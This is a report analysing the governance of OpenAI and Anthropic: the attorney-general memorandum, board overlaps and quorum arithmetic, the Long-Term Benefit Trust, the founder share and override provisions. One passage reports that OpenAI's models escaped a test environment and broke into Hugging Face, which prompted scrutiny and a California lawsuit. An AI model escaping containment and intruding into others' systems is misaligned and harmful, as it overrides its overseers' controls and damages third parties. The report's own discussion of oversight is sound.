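The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with the nonprofit, contains Bonta's conditions. Jennings set nearly identical conditions in a Statement of No Objection. The table uses the memorandum's paragraph numbers, and its right-hand column relies mostly on Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review.

| Paragraph | Commitment | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
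| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California | Still in San Francisco |
| 2, 7 | The Foundation keeps its Class N powers and vetoes | No known breach |
| 3, 4 | Both bodies have the same mission; the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, stays published | Charter still online |
| 5, 6 | Foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public | No announced change |
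| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Clause is in OpenAI Group's charter; critics doubt the practice |
| 9–11 | The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair is not a director of the business | Kolter still chairs it |
| 12 | Continued work to reduce risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but also lawsuits |
| 13 | Free access to OpenAI Group's staff, research and models | Contract not public |
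| 14 | A second Foundation-only director within a year | Christiano, September 2026 |
| 15, 16 | Independent majority on OpenAI Group's board; audit, compensation and nominating committees with only independent members | Committee membership not public |
| 17 | Public report on the mission at least once a year | None by September |
| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general | Nothing public |
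| 19, 20 | 21 days' notice of major changes; the Foundation pays for the state's experts | No known case |
| 21 | Yearly training on duties for directors who sit on both boards | Nothing public |

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. Under paragraph 8, however, when OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who sued them for delaying a profitable release on safety grounds would therefore have a weak case.

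In a May 2025 letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected that the planned corporation's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter created one, as the old subsidiary's operating agreement did. The final charter creates that duty only for safety and security. Neither attorney general defined those terms, except to include everything the safety committee decides. The duty probably doesn't cover lobbying against a safety law, though that might affect the public more than a product launch does, and it might not cover a military contract. OpenAI's own directors initially decide what it covers.

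Even where the clause applies, the mission does not always favour caution. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early benefits humanity, and the clause would allow them to vote for the release. The clause rules out one bad reason for a release but leaves the judgment to the directors.

The right to staff and technology in paragraph 13 may be the Foundation's most underused power. OpenAI Group must supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, without payment, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement. The Foundation could, for example, ask for a team of engineers to test models on its behalf. In September 2026 the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the business, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit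 is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That accurately describes who employs the researchers, but it fits badly with an agreement that lets a committee of the nonprofit overrule them.

The agreement excludes employees and managers from counting as independent directors and leaves OpenAI Group's board to decide whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgment. The coalition considers most of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, including Vélez and Vince, whose companies are prominent OpenAI customers.

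The reporting duties are stricter than Delaware's, which do not require a public benefit corporation to report publicly. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, a cut in its own Class N rights or a move out of California. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto such a plan, but it allows three weeks to negotiate or prepare a court case, starting only when the notice is complete.

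### What two votes can do

When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's board had eight directors, seven of whom also became directors of OpenAI Group. By November 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom sat on both boards, so the share serving on both had fallen from 88% to 82%. Every director of OpenAI Group was also a director of the Foundation.

The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI wrote on its website that a second director would "transition" to that role. OpenAI instead recruited Christiano from outside and left the other nine directors where they were. He satisfies California's clause if "current" means in office at the deadline. He clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two Foundation-only directors in total. The *OpenAI Report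 Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreements, accepted that his appointment met the requirement but called it "the bare minimum".

With eleven directors and no vacant seats, the quorum is six, unless OpenAI has changed that rule since 2016. Kolter and Christiano are too few to form a quorum, and the other nine directors can meet without them. If all eleven attend, a motion needs six votes, so the two need support from four other directors. If only six attend, a motion needs four votes, so they need support from two.

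With all eleven directors present, a motion needs six votes, so the two can change the result only when the other nine split 5–4.

The two Foundation-only directors could pass a motion alone only if the quorum were no more than three. The usual minimum of one third of the board would let four directors meet, and at such a meeting the two could block a motion but not pass one. A nonprofit's charter can set a lower quorum, but that would help any other two directors just as much. It would make more sense to require a Foundation-only director to be present for a quorum, or to require the vote of one for decisions about OpenAI Group. The attorneys general did not ask for either requirement.

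Kolter and Christiano may have more influence when the Foundation deals with OpenAI Group, for instance over staff and services. Under the 2016 bylaws, nobody can void a contract between two organisations merely because they share directors, provided that a majority of the disinterested directors approved it with full information, even if those directors are too few for a quorum. If a seat on both boards counts as an interest, Kolter and Christiano are the Foundation's only disinterested directors. They would also be just enough for the committee of at least two disinterested directors that a 2025 amendment to Delaware's code calls for when most of a board has a conflict. This does not give them a full veto, because the board could defend a contract as fair without their approval, and a court might not treat a second board seat as a material interest.

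They would also matter if the Foundation wanted to replace the chief executive. Dismissing him directly would require six of OpenAI Group's eight nonemployee directors to agree. But a majority of the Foundation's board can replace OpenAI Group's directors, and the new board could then dismiss him. A majority is six of the eleven votes, so with Kolter and Christiano in favour, four of the eight would be enough. Those four would first have to remove their colleagues from the business's board, which would be hard for people who have worked together for years.

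### Formal control and actual oversight

In November 2025, the coalition called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, which would have given the nonprofit no say over safety. Its main worry was that directors who sit on both boards might be loyal primarily to the business, which it argued would make the power to hire and fire them "effectively meaningless". Ellen Aprill similarly fears that the prospect of profit may dazzle such directors.

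OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. This argument has some merit, because the outside directors in 2023 complained that information was kept from them, and people on the business's board routinely see its plans and accounts. But Kolter gets this information without a seat on that board. The agreements let him attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive. OpenAI could extend the same rights to more Foundation directors, so the need for information does not justify having nine people on both boards.

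The coalition became more critical in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked whether the Foundation's safety committee had known of the earlier warning signs, and found no public answer. But Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had met no resistance. OpenAI has also put the committee in charge of overseeing the company's investigation of the attack. So the committee does use its power, but outsiders cannot tell whether it learns of problems in time.

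Christiano would be an unusual choice if OpenAI only wanted a compliant board. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. The *Report Card* describes the timing of his appointment, weeks after the Hugging Face news, as closer to public relations than to planning. OpenAI may have wanted both a critical director and good publicity, but what he can achieve depends more on the committee's access and staff than on why OpenAI invited him.

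Critics also fault the Foundation for spending slowly. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its assets. American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, but this rule does not apply to the Foundation because it counts as a public charity.

### Foundations that control companies elsewhere

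Charitable foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, and the best evidence on them comes from Denmark. These Danish foundations have no owners, usually exist to keep their companies going, and answer to a public authority that can remove their board members.

Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, is the closest comparison with OpenAI. Its parent foundation holds about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how much to change the board's membership, and seven directors, including the chair, announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, also became chair of the company. A foundation can evidently replace a company's board while owning little more than a quarter of its shares. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted because the business was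 losing ground to a competitor, a reason any investor might have had.

Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well as the others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. The lower manager turnover could reflect patience or weak supervision.

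*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), the study most relevant to OpenAI, compares 113 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies were more profitable where the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management, so that its members saw the business roughly as outside owners would. OpenAI has chosen to keep very little distance between its foundation's board and the company's management. Nobody has comparable data on whether distance helps a foundation put safety ahead of revenue. My guess is that it does, since a board that can judge a company's profits coolly should find it easier to judge its risks.

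The same eleven directors run the OpenAI Foundation and decide how OpenAI's business is run. The German engineering company Bosch separates these roles. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch's shares and is funded by their dividends, but it has no voting rights. A trust company with a tiny stake holds about 93% of the votes.

### Who can enforce the promises

Musk, an early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. Shortly before the trial, he told the court that he would also seek Altman's removal as chief executive, and OpenAI protested that the late change left no case to try (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). The trial ended in May 2026 and left the structure in place. In September, Altman was still on both boards, the Foundation still held its Class N shares, and OpenAI Group's charter was unchanged. The trial's lasting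 effect on governance was its testimony, which supplied most of what the public knows about how the Foundation supervises the business.

The attorneys general are now the main enforcers. They can sue if Foundation directors betray the mission, for example by keeping directors of the business who undermine it. California can also sue over the terms of its contract. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract ends only if both sides agree in writing. It lists no penalties for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. Members of the public, who are the nonprofit's beneficiaries, have no rights under it. The OpenAI Charter also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, but that promise is weaker still. The agreements require OpenAI Group to publish it as one of its principles,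 but the coalition noted that it would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company.

An attorney general who wants to stop a charity can do so quickly. In 2002 the trustees of a school for needy children tried to sell their controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won an injunction on the ground that a sale would hurt the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that the plan had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% and that its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. The school's trust lost money for the town's benefit. Elected officials may have aims other than the charity's, and California's agreement with OpenAI mentions jobs and tax revenue several times.

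Bonta's office has shown that it will act against OpenAI. It began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

### What a share sale would change

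OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself change the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Because the Foundation elects the whole board, OpenAI Group could claim controlled-company status and be exempt from some of the stock exchange's independence rules. The attorney-general agreements would still require an independent majority and independent committees, which is stricter than what the exchange requires of controlled companies.

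A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission, because they would need to own only $2 million of the company's shares instead of 2%. Paragraph 8 should protect directors in safety and security cases, but it would not help them in a dispute over, say, giving a product away to poor countries. Directors who expect lawsuits may become more careful about such decisions.

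The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force if OpenAI goes public. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and investment bankers may suggest that a simpler structure would fetch a higher price. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice, but the Foundation's eleven directors would make the decision. Nine of them also sit on the board that the Class N shares are meant to control.

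## How Anthropic divides control between a trust, its founders and shareholders

At OpenAI, most of the people who choose the directors of the business are directors of it themselves. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and none of the trustees sits on the board or owns Anthropic stock. But since the company listed in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held most of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. If the trustees and the founders had a serious dispute, the outcome would depend on a few rules about tied votes, one shared board seat and how the Trust can be ended.

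### The trustees

The Trust has five positions, which Anthropic wanted to fill with experts on AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so a rising share price gives them no reason to favour a risky plan. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then.

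Under the current rules, which Zinner (2026) describes from the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a majority of the trustees appoints each new trustee after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Anthropic used its controlled-company status to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee, so she hears about every proposed trustee in advance, though the notice requirement does not give the committee a veto.

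This method keeps investors and executives out of the choice, but it also makes a bad choice hard for anyone outside the Trust to correct. Three of the five trustees can make every appointment. If a renewal takes the same vote as an appointment, those three could also replace two dissenters within a year. One position was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, so three of the four trustees would have had to agree on a candidate.

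Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the first five trustees. In October, Lichtenberg (2026) listed three others in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined as Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson finished their terms, according to Anthropic, but Lichtenberg did not list him.

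Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, which supports his conclusion. The first group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, so a talent for judging people may matter more than technical knowledge. But the directors they have chosen, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, also come from business and politics. Most of the board's technical knowledge of AI therefore comes from Dario Amodei, the executive the board is supposed to supervise.

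The trustees elect and remove their directors, advise Anthropic's leaders on the risks and social effects of AI, and receive notice of some major steps before the company takes them, but they do not manage the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter in force that October, lists steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but the trustees cannot stop a deal themselves.

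The trustees also cannot dismiss an executive. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that this applied to the chief executive and the president (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The directors the trustees elect can vote to dismiss an executive, but they owe their duties to the company and need not follow the trustees' wishes. If the trustees thought Anthropic was being reckless, their only strong response would be to replace directors until the board agreed with them.

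### From one seat in five to four in seven

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it created the Class T stock, which let the Trust's trustees elect one of the company's five directors. Morley and colleagues explained that this number would grow as time passed or as the company reached certain milestones. TIME reported that it would rise to two in July 2024 and three that November. According to Zinner, a new charter in February 2026 gave the Trust four seats on a board of seven, and the listing did not change that number.

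The listing did change who elects the other three directors.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The Trust | The Trust, with an extra approval for one seat |
| 2 (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Holders of common stock | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| 1 (Yasmin Razavi) | Holders of voting preferred stock, meaning outside investors | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |

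Outside investors thus lost the only seat they could fill. Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, could stay for years, but she would need the founders' support, not the investors'. Investors had more formal power under earlier charters. loops notes that these required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director, and that Anthropic kept the list of those matters in an unpublished agreement. On a board of seven, 61% would mean five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter over the objections of the other three.

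### What each class of shares can do

The charter Anthropic adopted for the listing separates three rights that normally go together: a claim on profits, a vote on general matters, and a vote to elect the majority of the board.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders personally, and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
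| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals, the election of the three remaining directors and most other matters that come before shareholders. Anthropic defines the Class F share's weight as a percentage of the vote, so if the Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes double too. Anthropic can therefore sell any amount of new stock without the founders losing their majority.

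The Class N shares make this protection more important because they can gain votes. Amazon and Google, the largest outside holders, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in Class N stock, which converts to voting Class A stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a sale could shift control at an ordinary company, but at Anthropic it would only redistribute the 49.9%.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund of its own. Those shares have a claim on profits but do not affect the general vote.

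The co-founders also own Class A shares, and the percentages in the filings can be misleading about their position. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Because around a third of the company's stock is non-voting Class N, the founders' tenth amounts to about 15% of the Class A shares. If they vote those shares the same way as the Class F share, they have roughly 57% of the general vote.

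Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the founders can vote their personal shares however they like. A founder who loses an argument inside the Founder LLC can still vote against the others with personal shares, but this would change the result only if the decision needed much more than a simple majority.

### How the founders decide together

The Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom many people call a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out.

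Founder control was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds that the first gave control to the Trust and included no founder share. The plan became public in September, when CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report by The Information that the company was asking shareholders to approve it and had modelled it on the data analytics company Palantir. There was a practical reason to settle the matter before the listing, since the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add similar control seven years after going public and are now defending it in Delaware's Court of Chancery, according to the Legal 500.

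Each continuing founder has one vote, and in principle a majority decides how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need more. With all seven members, any four can direct 50.1% of the company's general vote. Dario Amodei has no more say than the others, unlike the founders who lead Meta and SpaceX, each of whom controls his company through his own shares.

If no majority forms, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, provided there is a quorum. Suppose one founder leaves and the other six split 3–3 on a shareholder proposal. If the Class A votes go 60–40 in favour, the Class F votes also divide 60–40, and the proposal passes. This makes public investors the tie-breaker, an arrangement the Legal 500's lawyer admitted he would not have thought of. But the founders' personal shares count in the Class A vote, so each camp would pull the result a little towards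 its own side.

The arrangement has no expiry date. Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave, because each remaining founder's vote gains weight. A majority takes three votes with five members but only two with three members, so two people could then direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, except on decisions that need a higher threshold. The rule about departures takes effect only when fewer than three eligible founders remain.

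A founder must keep some shares to be eligible, but not many. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. For a typical founder, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price. The low minimum lets the founders keep their charitable promises without losing control, but they could also bear only a small part of the financial cost of a bad decision while keeping all of their votes. A cautious reader might like that, because founders with less money at stake have less reason to rush.

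If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, another 450 days must pass before the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The founders' control would therefore end about a year and a half after their number first fell below three. Dissolving the Founder LLC can also end their control. Once it ends, the Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

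The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Large American companies have mostly abandoned this staggered design because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. It slows a hostile buyer, who has to win at least two annual elections to get a majority of the board. While the Trust still elects four directors, a buyer could never win a majority that way, so staggering adds little protection. It would matter most if the Trust's rights had ended.

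### A board of six and a tied vote

The rules about ties became relevant in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent whom the Trust had elected, resigned from Anthropic's board, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors elected by the Trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (the Amodeis and Razavi). Kreps's seat was still empty in early October.

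Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Suppose the Amodeis and Razavi had voted to release a powerful model early and the Trust's three directors had voted against it. A tied motion fails under Delaware's default rules, but Dario Amodei could have used the tie-break to pass this one.

Suppose instead that the Trust's three directors had proposed holding the model back for more tests and the other three had opposed them. The proposal would have failed even without the chief executive's extra vote, because a tied motion fails. The extra vote therefore only helped him pass tied motions that he supported.

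On a motion to dismiss him, Amodei would clearly have had a conflict and could not have broken the tie. But the outcome would still have depended on who was in the room. If Anthropic's bylaws followed Delaware's default quorum, which is four for a board with seven seats, the possibilities were:

- All six attend and Amodei abstains. The motion needs four votes, so the Trust's three directors lose.
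- Amodei leaves the meeting and the other five stay. The motion needs three votes, so the three win.
- Amodei, his sister and Razavi all stay away. Only three directors attend, and they cannot hold a valid meeting.

The Trust had a majority of the seats but could not use it against a united opposition. The trustees could have solved this by electing a fourth director, who would have supplied both the quorum and the winning vote, and loops urged them to do so. The episode is weak evidence about the trustees' independence, since a careful search for a director can take months, but it shows that a right to elect directors gives no protection while trustees leave it unused.

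It is unclear whether the charter that took effect at the listing kept the tie-break.

Ties remain possible because the Trust's control of its fourth seat is now weaker. Zinner found in the final prospectus that one of the Trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, said in a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times that a founder-controlled committee of the board can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. "Help" implies that the committee cannot do this alone, but the founders have a way to resist a director they dislike.

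The board therefore has three directors whom the Trust chooses freely, three whom the founders can elect, and one whom the trustees propose but the founders can contest. Anyone acceptable to both sides for that last seat would probably be a moderate. If the sides could not agree, the seat might stay empty, and a 3–3 split would again be possible. The Trust has a say in four of the seven seats but can be sure of only three if the founders are determined to oppose it.

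Fried told the newspaper that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. He has a point about everyday governance, because the Trust still elects more directors than anyone else and most boards settle most matters without a contested vote. However, the Trust exists mainly for crises, when the seat does matter.

### Who can overrule the Trust

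When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described the design as experimental and said that most changes would come by agreement between the trustees and the board or the shareholders. It also included what it called failsafe provisions, which would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained board seats.

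*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, bases its argument on these provisions. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or the trust agreement. If a few large shareholders could reach the threshold, they could abolish the Trust whenever they objected to its decisions. They might never have to, because trustees who knew this would avoid provoking them. The Trust would then look independent until a serious conflict arose, when it would give way. The essay recommends that Anthropic publish the terms and promise to announce any changes, but does not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

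Because the milestones were secret, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also raised the possibility that the Trust would never get its board majority. A later update dropped this concern after TIME published the schedule, but kept the one about shareholders' power.

Anthropic's charter partly addresses that concern. In the pre-listing version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary common stock required the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that seemed to include the Trust, and loops thought this agreement might require the trustees to elect directors in certain ways.

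The listing appears to have changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. This would explain why Anthropic gave employees Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters. The Information reported in September that the company planned a class of employee stock to break ties on some corporate issues. The founders hold well under two thirds of the votes, so they would need allies for any change that required a large supermajority.

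OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff also have votes through Class E shares. They are likely to side with management, because they all work for the founders and many own stock that would lose value if the Trust's directors halted the company's main product. But The Irish Times reported that some employees want Anthropic to slow the training of new models, and the founders might lose the vote if they tried to abolish the Trust in order to release a model that the staff considered dangerous. The employees' shares therefore protect the Trust better against a plainly reckless proposal than against one that most of the staff find reasonable.

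The founder share and the Trust's rights can end independently of each other, which produces four possible arrangements.

| | Trust's rights in force | Trust's rights ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder share in force | Trust elects four directors, founders can elect three | Founders can elect all seven |
| Founder share ended | Trust elects four, Class A holders elect three | Class A holders elect all seven |

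The table assumes that the board keeps seven seats and that the general vote fills any seat the Trust no longer fills. On that assumption, the founders would gain most from ending the Trust now, since they would go from three directors to seven. They would gain nothing from ending it after their own share had gone, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point on. The Trust's independence is thus weakest while the founders are present, which may well be when Anthropic builds its most dangerous systems.

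Anthropic also planned for the Class T share passing to a holder not bound by the mission. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL.com. This is a modest safeguard, because the directors of a PBC have a lot of discretion.

### Is an override a flaw?

Fried sees the power to end the Trust as a strength. Fortune (2026) describes his research on "mission guardians", people whom a company empowers to protect its purpose against its owners. His cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried said the guardians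 "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and were hard to remove.

He thinks OpenAI repeated this mistake when it put its business under a nonprofit board that answered to nobody, and that Anthropic avoided it because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust's power. Guardians can be foolish or become captive to a narrow cause, so owners need a way to end their power that is too difficult to use casually.

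So Fried describes the provision as protection against bad trustees, and the 2024 essay describes the same provision as a threat to good ones. The disagreement depends on whether a guardian who is too strict would do more harm than one who is too weak. At an ice-cream company, a guardian who is too strict costs the owners money, while one who is too weak does the world very little harm. At a company that warns of catastrophic risks from its own products, a weak guardian could do far more harm than a strict one, mostly to people who own no shares. That argues for a much higher threshold than Fried's example would suggest, but not for removing the override, because a trust that nobody could overrule might also make a catastrophic mistake, such as handing the company to someone worse.

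Fried praised the override as a power that belonged to investors, but the founders now have more than half of the general vote, so no supermajority is possible without them. This weakens his argument in one respect, because outside investors can override bad trustees only if the founders agree. The founders are also among the people supervised by the directors chosen by the trustees.

### Could Anthropic repeat OpenAI's crisis?

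Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2023, just after OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that he told them it could not. He was right at the time because the Trust elected only one of five directors. Anthropic's broader argument was that its directors have duties to shareholders, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors did not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability had been a central aim, but that she could imagine something similar happening there.

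The Trust has since gained its majority, and Hadfield's answer looks better. If the four directors it elects decided to dismiss Dario Amodei on safety grounds, they could do so even if the other three stayed away, because four of seven directors are both a quorum and a majority under Delaware's defaults. The founders could not remove those four through the general vote, because ordinarily only the Trust can remove them.

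The founders could also use their influence over the shared seat to prevent the majority from forming. Or they could appeal to the employees and, if Mowshowitz is right, join them in overruling the Trust, then elect a new board and reinstate the chief executive. They would have a formal procedure for doing this, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign.

A formal procedure is better than a sudden staff revolt because it gives directors time to present their evidence to employees, which OpenAI's board never did. But it also means that Anthropic's directors could win the legal argument, follow every rule on voting, notice and quorum, and still lose to a coalition of the chief executive's colleagues and staff. The Trust can probably make the founders explain themselves and can delay them, but whether it can stop them depends on persuading Anthropic's employees.

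### The founders' case and the investors' doubts

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. The filing warns investors that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests over any period and reduce the value of their shares. Founder control protects the company from shareholders who would punish a costly delay. The Trust could not fully do this alone, because it has no vote on shareholder proposals or on the other three directors.

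The argument is reasonable for outside shareholders, but it does not justify the founders' influence over one of the Trust's seats, because outside shareholders had no say in that seat anyway. That influence protects the founders from the trustees. Anthropic might answer that trustees can make bad decisions too, and that people who have spent years on AI safety are better judges of a director than a physicist and a former central banker. This answer has some force, given who the trustees are, but it undermines the company's case for having financially disinterested trustees.

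Institutional investors object more to how voting power is distributed than to the company's mission. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The Irish Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves", although his group will wait to see how the structure works. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, could think of no comparable company and called the structure an interesting experiment. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares in its filing that they will generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote or director election.

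Shareholders' returns may not suffer when founders keep control. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is poor evidence that founder control causes success, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control. Share returns also don't measure whether a company handles dangerous technology well.

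Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers in the months before the listing, and few of them asked about governance. He expected the company to choose safety over money and thought this might put some investors off. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in the public offering. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital explained the attitude: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Shareholders who feel they must own Anthropic, and who have 49.9% of the vote, are unlikely to restrain its founders or its trustees.

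## Conflict-of-interest rules and executives' private investments

A person has a conflict of interest when they help make a company's decision and stand to gain personally from it. Executives and directors of AI developers own shares in chip makers, power companies and software firms, some of which sell to the developer or buy from it. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company whose directors they elect, but few other people with power at AI developers are bound by a similar rule.

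American company law allows deals in which a director has a personal stake, since a supplier that a director part-owns may offer the best terms. Delaware law sets out ways to approve them, and courts rarely interfere with a deal approved in one of those ways. These rules apply to OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations. SpaceX is a Texas company, and the deals among Musk's businesses raise separate questions.

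### Approving a deal under section 144

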